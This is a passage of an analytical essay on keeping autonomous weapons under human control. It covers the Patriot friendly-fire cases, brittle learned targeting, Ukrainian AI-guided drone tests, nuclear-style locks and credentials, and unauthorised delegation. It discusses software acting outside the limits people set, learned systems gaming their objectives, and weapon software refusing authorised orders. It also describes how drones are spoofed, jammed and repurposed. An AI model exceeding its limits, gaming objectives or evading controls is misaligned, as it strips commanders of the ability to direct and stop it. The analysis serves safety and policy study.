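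Even a system with fixed rules can carry out an order in a way the commander did not intend. During the 2003 Iraq war, after a Patriot unit had shot down a friendly Tornado aircraft, the US Army put its launchers on standby so that any engagement would need a deliberate human step. A tactical director later ordered units to bring their launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, but the change automatically triggered an engagement, which became the second friendly-fire incident. The advocacy group, which takes the case from John Hawley's study of the Patriot, concludes that "the machine decided". It would be more exact to say that the software followed a rule its programmers had encoded, and that the director did not know the rule or had forgotten it. Investigators could at least find the rule afterwards.

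Learned software may contain no such rule. Engineers show a neural network many labelled pictures of radars and other vehicles, and adjust it until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes down what makes something a radar, so nobody can compare the network's criterion with the order. If most of the radars in the training pictures stood on bare hilltops, the network may respond partly to hilltops. It would then do well in tests with similar pictures but miss a radar in a wood, even though nothing had malfunctioned.

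Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, contrast such systems with the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the late 1980s that homes on radar signals. Its simple tracking functions behave predictably. It will miss a radar that is not transmitting, but the commander can know this in advance. A munition that uses camera images may find the silent radar, but it may also fail in ways that nobody foresaw. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this brittleness, meaning that performance can fall quickly when conditions differ from the training data, even in ways a person would consider irrelevant.

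They add that testing can contribute to the problem. Developers may train a system on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate parts of Europe. If they keep adjusting it to do better there, it may do worse in the tropics, even though its training data included them. Project Maven, the US Defense Department's programme for finding objects in drone footage, is a real example of a gap in the data. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, its first representative training data came from American operations in Afghanistan and the wider region. When Russia invaded Ukraine and analysts used Maven to follow refugee movements there, it was of little use, and the programme had to add satellite images of Ukraine. People could notice the problem because they were looking at Maven's output, but nobody is looking at the output of a munition that is out of contact.

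An average from testing can hide this kind of failure. To extend the invented example, suppose testers ran four-fifths of their trials in clear weather, where recognition succeeded 98 per cent of the time, and one-fifth in fog, where it succeeded 58 per cent. The average is 90 per cent. But on a foggy night the commander should use 58 per cent, and the overall chance that a munition executes the order as she meant it falls from 86 to about 55 per cent. If the testers ran no trials in fog, she has no measured success rate to use for that night.

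A high confidence score from the software does not guarantee that it has identified a target correctly. Devitt describes a ground robot whose software gives 95 per cent confidence that the object ahead is an enemy truck. The score measures how well the input fits the model, and the "truck" might be cardboard cut-outs of wheels that the enemy has put up to fool it. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* accepts that no testing regime can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts. It places much of the responsibility on commanders, who can restrict the area, the types of target and the duration. Such limits are barriers to misuse, and they also support positive control because they can keep a weapon within the conditions in which testers have seen it work.

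### Tests and guidance under jamming

Most of the recent evidence about the execution step comes from the war in Ukraine, and it concerns a narrower task than the radar mission. A pilot flies a small drone by video link and chooses a target, and software then steers the drone through the final approach (terminal guidance), even if jamming cuts the link. According to Breaking Defense (2025), terminal guidance covered only the last 100 to 1,000 metres, and of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine contracted for in 2024, only 10,000 definitely had it.

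Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, describes a pilot with the call sign Mex who struck what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away and said he could not have hit it without the software. The drone locks on to the camera image of a target and keeps flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. Its software also recognises cars, motorcycles and other objects. Mex said that if he sets his mark while approaching a car from two or three kilometres away, the software adjusts the aim to the car. This helps if he meant to hit that car, but if two cars are near his mark, the software may aim at the wrong one.

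Autonomy reportedly makes drones much more likely to hit their targets. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that, mainly because of jamming, most units hit their targets with only 30–50 per cent of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10 per cent. The official predicted that AI would raise the rate to about 80 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones could often do what had taken eight or nine.

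CSIS drew on interviews with officers and manufacturers for these figures, and the manufacturers have products to sell. The figures also allow for a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than on a specific point. The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Going from 15 to 75 per cent is a fivefold improvement, but a unit that already hit with 40 per cent of its drones would improve less than twofold by reaching 75 per cent.

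In September 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported that it and Brave1, the state's defence-technology cluster, had tested guidance systems from seven companies (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. Six of the seven teams passed.

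A pass on this rule is weak evidence about any single system. If a drone hits with probability *p* on each attempt, it passes with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A drone that hits half the time passes half the time, and one that hits 70 per cent of the time passes 78 per cent of the time. The group result is more informative. If all seven systems hit only half the time, six or more would pass only about 6 per cent of the time, so at least some are probably better than that, though the test covered only one scenario. The ministry also announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. That count could rise because there are more such drones, even if each is no more likely to hit.

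Earlier in 2026, the ministry's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials* described trials in harsher conditions. Drones from eight manufacturers flew missions of up to 25 km under several types of electronic warfare, and some models completed the full cycle of tests. This shows that some designs can work under jamming, but not how often they do.

Jamming also affects whether a weapon stays in the right place. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), the ministry describes drones that work out their position by comparing roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite images. In the radar mission, a munition without satellite navigation would need something similar to tell whether it was inside the 10 km square. Long flights leave more room for error. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert warned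 that a system error on an autonomous flight of 200 km could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. A frontline pilot told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "raw, unfinished tech" that handled vehicles on uneven terrain badly.

The ministry says a human still decides on each strike. Its tests therefore begin after someone has approved a target, but the radar munitions must find and classify their targets on their own.

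### Whose instructions does the software carry?

In a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, legal scholar Tim McFarland argues that an autonomous weapon cannot take control away from people, because its software is itself a means of human control. People write the software, so they define the process by which the weapon responds to its surroundings, whether they specify fixed steps or a procedure for learning. Barring malfunctions, that software determines when the weapon attacks. McFarland therefore sees a choice between a decision a person makes live and a decision process a person specified earlier. The commander still decides to launch, although her decision may be more like setting a policy than picking a target.

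In a monograph for the US military, Deveraux (2026) similarly argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them.

McFarland is right that the weapon has no will of its own to oppose its commander's. But his argument is about where the weapon's instructions come from, which doesn't settle whether the commander's instruction takes effect, as positive control requires. In the Patriot case, people had written all the code, but the programmers' instructions prevailed over the director's and produced an attack he had not meant to order. The phrase "barring malfunctions" also excludes a good part of what a commander needs assurance about.

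Learning makes the difficulty worse. A reader commented beneath the post that they could not see how programmers would still have control once a machine had learned something the programmers did not anticipate. McFarland replied that developers would have to constrain what a weapon could learn and verify the learning software like any other program. He left open whether they must anticipate every change in behaviour or only keep it within acceptable limits. Keeping behaviour within limits is more realistic, but it requires tests that can establish those limits, and brittle systems are hard to test that way.

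His definition of meaningful control is more demanding than his claim about software. It requires whatever human or technical measures will ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and the law, and it permits autonomy only where someone can show that the weapon meets those constraints. This is close to positive control with an added legal condition.

### Orders written in advance

Devitt proposes giving the commander a larger role in setting the software's instructions. Some autonomous systems act too fast for her to follow, others act so slowly that her attention drifts, and a swarm does too many things at once. Since she cannot deliberate during such events, Devitt wants her to do so beforehand and record her decisions in an "advance control directive". Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which patients state what medical treatment they would want if they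 could no longer decide for themselves.

The directive would describe the weapon's capabilities and vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions the commander authorises, her goals and attitude to risk, the legal obligations, and who is responsible for what. It would also specify the records the weapon must keep. To prepare the directive, the commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones. For the radar mission, she might authorise attacks on two radar types, forbid any within 300 metres of a listed hospital, and require the munitions to hold off if fog degraded their cameras. A director who had rehearsed the Patriot's responses this way might have remembered what "ready" would do.

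Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. She cites extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because choices near the end of life change rapidly with the patient's condition. War is no more predictable. She gives the example of the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. The number of cases also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is more than a commander will rehearse.

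Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine to functions for which planning is feasible, and that the machine cannot change its mind or deviate from what the commander has authorised. The first point is persuasive, at least for narrow missions. The second holds only for the directive as encoded, so in her truck example, the robot could attack the cardboard wheels while complying with a directive to attack enemy trucks.

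Her proposal also does less for orders to stop. The directive governs periods when nobody can intervene, so it can provide for changes the commander foresees, such as fog, but not for an unexpected ceasefire at 03:30. Devitt claims that if using an autonomous weapon is justified at all, a directive should set out the justification and expose it to scrutiny. She does not recommend any particular use.

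### Should a weapon be able to refuse an unlawful order?

Soldiers have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. An officer who wants to bomb a hospital usually needs other people to help, and one of them may object. With enough autonomous weapons, the officer may need only one willing operator. A weapon whose software blocked the attack could restore some of that protection. This would be a deliberate exception to positive control, because the order might come from an authorized person with valid codes.

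Replacing the exception with a definition, under which an unlawful order is never authoritative because nobody is entitled to give one, would not solve the problem. The weapon's software would still have to assess the lawfulness of every order to establish whether it was authoritative.

Smith (2017) is one of the few writers to consider automated systems that limit lethal force begun by humans. Most of the literature asks what a person should do within an automated weapon system. Smith argues that a bias towards human authority could hinder future restrictions on that authority. If policy treats human control as good in itself, it becomes hard to justify a machine that stops a human from committing a crime.

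How practical this is depends on what the software has to determine. Blocking any attack within a fixed distance of a listed hospital requires a map and reliable position data. Deciding whether the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain requires an estimate of that gain, which depends on plans the munition's software does not contain. An enemy who learned what markings triggered the block could also exploit it by painting them on radars. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes experiments in which pieces of tape made image-recognition software misread a stop sign as a speed limit.

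False refusals could be common even with good software. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one order in a thousand is unlawful, and that the software blocks 95 per cent of unlawful orders and 2 per cent of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would stop nine or ten unlawful attacks and about 200 lawful ones. Commanders would soon want to switch it off. The software might still be worth using, especially if it sent refused orders to a second officer for confirmation instead of blocking them outright, since preventing nine or ten unlawful attacks may justify delaying 200 lawful ones.

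McFarland's argument helps with the narrow version because a block around listed hospitals is also a human instruction. A higher authority gave it earlier, and it overrides a later order from someone below. The block therefore shifts some positive control from the local commander to the higher authority. The argument doesn't apply to software that assesses whether each attack is lawful, because no superior has decided the case in advance.

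The case for narrow blocks is therefore fairly strong, provided they apply only to orders to attack. If the software wrongly blocks an attack, the commander can often order it again. If it could also reject an order to stop, she might be unable to call off a weapon she had already released.

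## What does negative control require of an autonomous weapon?

On the evening before the radar mission, the twelve loitering munitions are still in their crates and nobody has authorised an attack. Negative control requires that they attack nothing before a valid order arrives, and nothing outside its terms afterwards. A force can fail to ensure this in at least four ways, and a measure that prevents one failure often does not prevent the others.

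### Four sources of unauthorised use

An insider may use a weapon without authority. For example, a technician with access to the store may launch a munition at a target of her own choosing, perhaps with valid codes, and everything works as it should. An enemy may capture a munition and reload it, or send false commands to one in flight. A malfunction may set one off, for example if a damaged wire arms the warhead while a soldier is unpacking it. The software may also act outside the limits people set for it. If engineers trained it to hit as many radars as possible and never penalised it for crossing a boundary, it may attack a radar two kilometres outside the square.

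A malfunction and software that exceeds its limits can look the same to people on the ground. But a malfunctioning munition has departed from its design, so an engineer can usually find the broken part and replace it. Software that exceeds its limits may be running exactly as built, so inspecting the hardware won't reveal the problem, and every munition with the same version would do the same in the same circumstances. A programming error resembles both, because it departs from what the programmer meant and is present in every copy.

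Negative control requires several safeguards because each one prevents only some failures. A coded lock may keep out the enemy, but it won't stop a technician who knows the code. Requiring a second person in the weapons store might stop the technician, but it won't prevent a short circuit. Better wiring prevents the short circuit but doesn't affect which radar the software selects as a target.

American policy on autonomous weapons gives less attention to disloyal insiders than to accidents or enemy interference. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the governing directive, lists many causes of "failure", including human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys, enemy cyberattacks and infiltration of the supply chain, but not disloyal insiders. The list is open-ended, and the directive also tells designers to guard against "unauthorized parties", which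 could include an insider. But it defines an unintended engagement as one that "commanders or operators" did not intend, so a deliberate attack on a village by an operator acting on his own initiative arguably falls outside the definition.

Nuclear policy does not assume that barriers are perfect. The Department of Defense's 2013 directive on nuclear weapons defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not happen. The department's handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* sets numerical limits for accidental detonation. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a plane crash, it must not exceed one in a million. The chapter sets no such limit for deliberate misuse, presumably because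 engineers cannot test how often people betray their orders the way they can test how a switch behaves in a fire. The directive on autonomous weapons calls for officials to set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but contains none.

### Nuclear barriers and their counterparts on a drone

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon until someone enters the right code. The crews of American strategic missiles, submarines and bombers also need a code from outside, which they receive only after the president has authorised an attack. The B-52 crews whom Clawson remembered had no electronic interlock of this kind.

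The lock makes it possible to hold a weapon without being able to use it. President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, when one worry was that an allied army, or Soviet troops who overran a base, might seize them. Later versions also limit the number of wrong attempts. If the limit were five, for example, a thief would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code, which has a million possible values.

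Anyone who has the code can open the lock. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said Strategic Air Command had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it feared the real codes might not be available in a war. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile, but the locks could still have been set to eight zeros.

On a drone, the counterpart would be a fuze that stays inert until it receives a code from headquarters, with a different code for each munition and mission. Public sources do not appear to describe such a fuze, though armed forces would have reason to keep it secret, and the directive on autonomous weapons does not explicitly require one. How much protection it gave would depend on when the code arrived. If an operator enters the code before launch, the lock protects the munition in storage but not in flight.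 If headquarters sends it by radio near the target, the lock protects the munition for longer but depends on a link that the enemy may be jamming.

The two-person rule guards against insiders. Whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, at least two screened people must be present, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. If one person in a thousand would misuse a weapon and commanders paired people at random, both members of a pair would be willing to do so only one time in a million. In practice, friends can conspire, and a junior technician may defer to a senior one. The 2013 directive also bars people with access to sensitive information about how to bypass a weapon's protections from serving on a two-person team that could give them access to a weapon.

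Software could easily require two operators to log in separately before it arms a drone. The American directive does not require this, and public sources do not appear to document an example. Large remotely piloted aircraft often have a pilot and a sensor operator, but dividing the work between two people does not mean that each must check the other. A two-person rule is also harder to apply to learned software. Two technicians can watch each other tighten a bolt, but neither can tell by looking at a new file of neural-network parameters what it will make the weapon do.

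Personnel screening tries to keep unreliable people away from the weapons. The American programmes combine a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of the person's file and qualifications, and an interview. Officials repeat the evaluation periodically and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard, but someone who passes every check can still become disloyal soon afterwards.

More people would need screening for an autonomous weapon, including the programmers, the people who label the training pictures, and whoever holds the keys for approving new software. Many of them presumably have security clearances, but the directive on autonomous weapons does not create an equivalent of the nuclear reliability programmes. It requires the services to certify that operators are trained, which shows that they are competent but not that they are loyal.

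The fourth barrier, a pair of devices called strong links and weak links, protects against accidents. The parts that fire a nuclear weapon are inside an enclosure that blocks stray electricity. The arming signal can enter only through a strong link, a switch that opens when it receives a specific pattern of long and short electrical pulses. Lightning or static is extremely unlikely to produce that pattern, and a wrong pattern locks the switch. The pattern doesn't need to be secret because it is meant to keep out accidental signals rather than thieves.

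Modern American weapons have two independent strong links. A person must enter the pattern for the "intent" link, and the weapon may not store it, so an internal fault cannot be mistaken for a human decision. A sensor supplies the pattern for the "trajectory" link after detecting the expected flight, such as a missile's passage out of the atmosphere and back. The weak link protects against damage severe enough that the barrier may fail. It is a part the weapon needs to detonate, such as a capacitor. It fails at a lower temperature than the strong link, so a fuel fire should disable it before the strong link melts.

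Some conventional munitions have a counterpart to the trajectory link, because many missile and artillery fuzes arm only after they sense the acceleration of launch. A drone's weak link might be a part of the firing circuit that fails early in a battery fire, though public accounts of armed drones do not appear to mention one.

The intent link suggests a useful design for autonomous weapons, though again there is no known example. Engineers could wire the warhead so that the target-recognition computer cannot produce the arming signal and an operator has to enter it at activation. No software fault could then arm a munition in its crate. Once the operator has entered the signal, however, the link does not prevent the weapon from mistaking a bread van for a radar and attacking it. Engineers could add a second link that allows arming only inside the square and during the two authorised hours,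 controlled by a small separate device with its own clock and position sensor. If the main computer's boundary check and the separate device each failed one time in a thousand, independently, both would fail together one time in a million. But if both took their position from the same satellite signals, a single false signal could cause both to fail.

### Barriers by layer

US Air Force doctrine sorts nuclear barriers into warhead design, the design of the aircraft or missile that delivers the warhead, and procedures. For an autonomous weapon, it makes sense to treat software and command systems as separate layers, because a change to either can alter what thousands of weapons do without anyone physically touching them.

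| Layer | Barrier | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Authentication of commands | Orders from someone without the key | Orders from a thief or insider who has the key |
| Software | Signed updates | Software that an outsider has altered | A harmful change that the developer has approved |
| Software | Limits on area and time | Attacks elsewhere or after the deadline | A wrong target inside the limits |
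| Software | Limits on target type | Attacks on objects the software classifies correctly | Attacks on objects it misclassifies |
| Platform | Arming interlock | Arming in storage or during transport | A wrong attack after a proper launch |
| Platform | Tamper response | Theft of keys and software | Reuse of motors, frames and explosives |
| Platform | Self-deactivation | Attacks by a lost or late munition | Anything before the deadline |
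| Doctrine | Named people who may activate the weapon | Honest confusion about who has authority | Someone who ignores the rule |
| Command system | Personal credentials | Activation by people without an account | Misuse by an account holder |
| Command system | Logs | Repeated misuse that investigators can trace | The first attack |
| Command system | Revocation | Use of a credential that someone has reported stolen | Use before anyone notices the theft |

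### False commands and false conditions

Authentication usually relies on a secret key that the sender and the munition share. The sender's computer combines the key with the message to calculate a short tag, and the munition repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. With a 64-bit tag, a random guess succeeds about once in 18 quintillion attempts. The message also needs a counter or a time stamp, because otherwise an enemy could record a genuine order to attack and retransmit it the next day.

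Some drones in the war in Ukraine apparently lack adequate checks of this kind. The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* quotes a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret, whose unit impersonates the operators of Russian drones to send them false commands. For a time, the unit exploited a command to reconnect, which made a drone disconnect from its real operator, fail to find another, and fall to the ground. The officer did not claim to have sent a drone against a target of his own. But a drone that accepts a false order to reconnect might also accept a false order to attack, unless its designers protected that command better.

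A report that a drone was "hacked" may mean only that someone intercepted its video. The headline of Sputnik's *New Handheld Device Lets Russian Troops Hack Ukrainian FPV Drone Feeds* (2026) suggests a takeover, but the Russian marine interviewed by the state outlet describes a receiver that shows the analogue video from a drone about two kilometres away. Troops can see the drone coming and take cover, but they cannot steer it. Encrypting the video would prevent this, but authentication would not.

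Secret's unit can also steer a drone without sending it a false command. Some drones respond to jamming by flying back to the last place where they had a stable signal. The unit jams such a drone until it turns back, stops jamming until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. Authentication does not prevent this because the drone is following its own genuine instructions. If a munition had a rule such as "attack when the link has been silent for five minutes", the enemy could trigger an attack by jamming the link for that long.

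In an article for the Modern War Institute, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that software should respond to such interference by withdrawing a weapon's permissions at once, but should restore them slowly, after the evidence has stayed good for some time or another sensor or an operator has confirmed it. Suppose a munition loses its link and its satellite position, and its software correctly stops it from attacking. If one good position reading then restores permission to attack, an enemy can control when the weapon fires by switching a jammer on and off.

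The delay helps because a jammed sensor is unlikely to look clean many times in a row. If each reading looks clean 30 per cent of the time, a munition that needs only one clean reading will soon get one. The chance that ten readings in a row all look clean is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, if the readings are independent. An enemy who understands the rule can defeat it by leaving the jammer off for ten readings, so the independent confirmation matters more than the delay. Oktenli offers an argument and a plan for testing, but no test results.

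A cable removes the radio link, so there is no signal to jam or imitate, but it does not protect against misuse by the person holding the other end. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that drones trailing an optical fibre now make up 70 per cent of those the National Guard of Ukraine uses, up from about a fifth. These figures do not show how many takeovers the cables have prevented. The Institute for the Study of War reported in October 2025 on Russian fibre-guided Molniya drones. One military blogger claimed a range of 20 kilometres for them, and another claimed a 40-kilometre cable. A Ukrainian expert noted that the cable reduces range and warhead size.

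A weapon can also resist takeover if it stops receiving commands. Some of Russia's long-range Geran drones steer themselves to a target that a pilot has picked, even after jamming has cut the link. An enemy can't divert such a drone with a false command once the link is cut, but its own operators can't order it to stop either.

Official American wording on takeover has become less direct. The 2012 version of the directive on autonomous weapons warned of failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version refers instead to unauthorised parties "interfering" with a system. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic criticises the deletion of "loss of control" as part of American resistance to the word "control". The new wording has the advantage of clearly covering tricks like Secret's jamming, where nobody takes over the drone, but it no longer explicitly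 mentions takeover, which is worse.

### Updates and limits

A signed update uses two mathematically related keys. The developer signs each new version of the software with a private key, and every munition carries a public key that can check signatures but cannot create them. An enemy who opens a captured munition therefore cannot use its key to sign false updates for the others. If the munitions all shared one secret key for commands, however, he might be able to forge commands to all of them, which is a good reason to give each munition its own.

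The signature proves who approved the software, but not that the software is safe. Safety depends partly on review before signing. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 for software across the department. The instruction treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security. A reviewer can read ordinary code, but a change to a trained network is a long list of numbers, so testing is the better safeguard there. The directive on autonomous weapons requires testers to check after each change that critical safety features still work, and to look for new ways the system can behave.

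Limits on area and time are stronger than limits on target type. A short program can check area and time by comparing the munition's position with four corner coordinates and its clock with a start and end time. Engineers can test that program thoroughly and keep it separate from the learned software. To check target type, the munition has to rely on the same recognition software whose mistakes the limit is supposed to catch, so a rule to attack only radars would not stop it from attacking a van that it had classified as a radar.

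Even the area limit needs a margin. If the munition's estimate of its position may be wrong by 300 metres, engineers should draw the boundary in the software 300 metres inside the real one on every side. The 10 km by 10 km square then shrinks to 9.4 km by 9.4 km, or about 88 per cent of the area the commander authorised. This margin protects only against ordinary inaccuracy, because a false satellite signal could produce a much larger error.

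The directive requires autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that commanders and operators intended, and otherwise to break it off or ask an operator for further input. That requirement is most useful if it is enforced by a separate program that the learned software cannot change or bypass. Researchers have repeatedly found non-weapon learned systems meeting their training objectives in ways their designers did not intend, which supports this caution.

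Requiring a person to approve every target would deal with the target-type problem more directly, but it would prevent fewer mistaken attacks than one might expect, because people also misidentify targets. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analysed recent military operations, attributed about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. A helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children because it believed it was preventing an attack, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. Such errors are a poor reason to trust a machine, however, since CNA did not compare the human error rate with that of any autonomous weapon.

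Negative control can hold even when the wrong target is attacked, because it requires only that the attack be authorised. If a munition misidentifies a bread van as a radar and attacks it without authorisation, negative control has failed. If an officer with the necessary authority looks at the same blurred picture and approves the van as a radar, the attack is authorised, but the people in the van are no safer.

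### Weapons in enemy hands

Some types of nuclear weapon have devices to protect against use by someone who has seized the weapon. A command disablement system lets a person put essential parts out of action without an explosion. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach those parts and destroys them automatically. The directive on autonomous weapons calls for "anti-tamper mechanisms" without describing them. On a munition, the most useful mechanism would probably erase the keys and target-recognition software when someone opens the casing.

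Both sides in Ukraine study and reuse each other's drones, so one captured drone can endanger the rest of its fleet. Матюшенко's Radio Svoboda article *Що бачить російський дрон. Українська РЕБ-майстерня зчитує коди російських БпЛА* describes a hidden Ukrainian workshop where specialists read the codes of Russian drones and analyse their construction, software and radio frequencies.

Militarnyi's *Russians Become Dependent on Repairing Captured Ukrainian VAMPIRE Bomber Drones* reports a network in Russia for repairing Vampires, heavy drones that drop large munitions. A Canadian analyst found a Russian catalogue of 3D-printed spare parts for them. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, adds that the workshops modify the software and repair the navigation and control channels, though its account seems to rest on the same research. If this is right, any protection the Vampire has against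 new software is not enough to keep it out of enemy service.

Other captured drones are reused only for parts. Litnarovych's *Russia Is Running Low on Drone Parts* cites a Russian officer's claim to the state agency TASS that one laboratory builds 300 to 400 attack drones every 15 days from parts of Ukrainian ones. Erasing keys would not prevent this, because parts such as motors still work once someone fits a new computer, whatever barriers the old software contained.

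The claims about long-range drones are more serious and less certain. Polskie Radio's *Ukraine warns captured drones may be used in Russian provocations* (2026) relays a report that Russia has probably begun to use captured Ukrainian aircraft for provocations. The evidence is interceptor-drone footage of an aircraft that resembles the Ukrainian FP-1 and FP-2, though a copy built in Russia could look much the same. The presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says in Channel 24's *Россия может использовать захваченные украинские дроны для провокаций в Европе* that Russia collects drones that have come down intact, repairs them and prepares them for such operations.

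A drone explosion in Moldova on 8 June 2026 shows how hard such cases can be to settle. Residents saw Ukrainian writing on the wreckage, and Moldova's foreign ministry thought the drone was very probably of Ukrainian origin. Ukraine's foreign minister said it was Russian. Nobody has published a final finding, so the explanation could be a navigation failure, jamming, deliberate interference or a repaired drone. A reused weapon is dangerous for its original owner partly because others may believe the owner authorised the attack.

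None of these reports describes a captured weapon that selected its own targets. Such a weapon would be more useful to its captor, who would need only a way to load a new mission, not a trained pilot or a radio link. Self-deactivation would help if a munition permanently disabled its warhead at 04:00, but not if it only switched itself off, since the captor could switch it on again. The mechanism also has to work after a hard landing or with a damaged battery, because enemies often find drones in that condition.

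### Credentials, logs and revocation

Technical barriers depend on doctrine to establish who may activate a munition, for which kinds of mission, and who takes over if that person is killed. Without those rules, the software has no correct list of users to check against. Doctrine can also separate jobs so that one officer writes the mission file, another approves it and a third activates the munition, which would make it harder for an insider to do all three alone.

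The command system then gives each of them a personal credential, such as a card with a cryptographic key. These are better than a password shared by the whole unit because they let a log record who did what. Logs may deter an insider who expects to face an inquiry, though not one who is about to defect. They need to be stored where the insider cannot edit them, with a copy kept off the munition because the explosion destroys any record on board.

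Revocation cancels a credential after a theft or a suspension. Suppose an enemy patrol captures an operator's tablet at 02:10, the unit notices at 02:40, and headquarters sends the cancellation at 02:45. Ten munitions receive it, but two others have lost contact and will keep accepting commands from the tablet. A credential that expires after an hour limits the danger even for those two, provided their clocks are right. Expiry doesn't help during the 35 minutes before the cancellation, when every munition within the tablet's reach would accept a false mission as genuine. Checking a credential also can't detect whether its rightful holder has delegated a decision to the munition that she had no authority to delegate.

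## How does unauthorised delegation differ from unauthorised use?

In her essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff argues that authority to use force is separate from authority to delegate tasks within it. If she is right, a commander who attacks only authorised targets can still break the rules on delegation.

Suppose headquarters adds one rule to the radar mission. The commander may still attack any mobile radar in the 10 km square, and in open country the munitions may find and attack radars by themselves. But within two kilometres of a town, an operator must look at the picture and approve each attack. A radar near the town starts transmitting. The operator already has five pictures waiting, and the aircraft are twenty minutes away, so the commander switches every munition to automatic. One munition destroys the radar and harms nothing else.

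This was unauthorised delegation, because she gave the munitions a task that headquarters had reserved for a person. It was not unauthorised use, because she was entitled to order that radar's destruction. She committed the breach when she changed the mode, and it would have been a breach even if the munitions had found nothing.

| | The rules allow this machine to have this task | The rules do not allow it |
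|---|---|---|
| An entitled person ordered this use | Authorised use and permitted delegation: the commander lets munitions attack radars by themselves in open country | Unauthorised delegation only: she lets them do so near the town |
| No entitled person ordered this use | Unauthorised use only: a technician sends a munition at a radar in open country | Both: the technician sends one, in automatic mode, at a radar near the town |

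The columns concern the machine and the task, regardless of who gives the order. If they also depended on who gave the order, "unauthorised use only" could never occur, because a technician with no authority over the attack has no authority to delegate any part of it.

Unauthorised delegation can occur without unauthorised use when the limit on what a machine may decide comes from a standing instruction or a safety rule, written by people who have no say over which radars to attack. Some orders, however, make an operator's approval a condition of the authority to attack. If headquarters authorised attacks near the town on that condition, an attack without approval was also unauthorised use, and the commander committed both wrongs. The distinction is still useful in such cases, because the barriers that stop the technician do not stop the commander.

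### Permissions for tasks and modes

The commander has a valid card, knows the codes, and is working in the right area at the right time, so every lock opens for her. A second person at the console would help only if he knew which decisions could be delegated to the munitions and had the authority to refuse her. If his job were only to confirm that the mission is genuine, he would let it proceed.

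In semi-automatic mode, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), a psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, recalls in *Patriot Wars* that when the Army first fielded it in 1984, official guidance told units not to use automatic mode. The equipment apparently did not enforce this rule. Patriot had the mode because it was available from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles, and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. A crew that switched to automatic in those years would have committed unauthorised delegation, even if the system fired only at aircraft the crew was entitled to shoot down.

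To prevent this, the software needs a list of who may give which task to which machine. For the radar mission, the list might look like this:

| Task | Mode | Who may assign it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for radars and report them | Automatic | Operator | Anywhere in the square |
| Attack radars in open country | Automatic | Mission commander | 02:00 to 04:00, approved software version |
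| Attack radars near the town | Operator approves each attack | Mission commander | Same hours and version |
| Attack radars near the town | Automatic | Mission commander, with approval from headquarters | One named radar at a time |

When the commander tries to switch all twelve munitions to automatic, the software checks the list and accepts the change only for open country. For the radar near the town, it sends a request to headquarters. Miller notes in *Command Responsibility* that commanders already require higher authority for actions that could cause significant harm to civilians, and that the US military already uses digital systems to keep its forces from firing on protected places. Requiring higher approval for a change of mode would apply the same practice to what a machine may decide. Approval should be needed only when the change gives the machine more to decide. Anyone on the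 crew should be able to take a task back at once, or the permission system could interfere with an order to stop.

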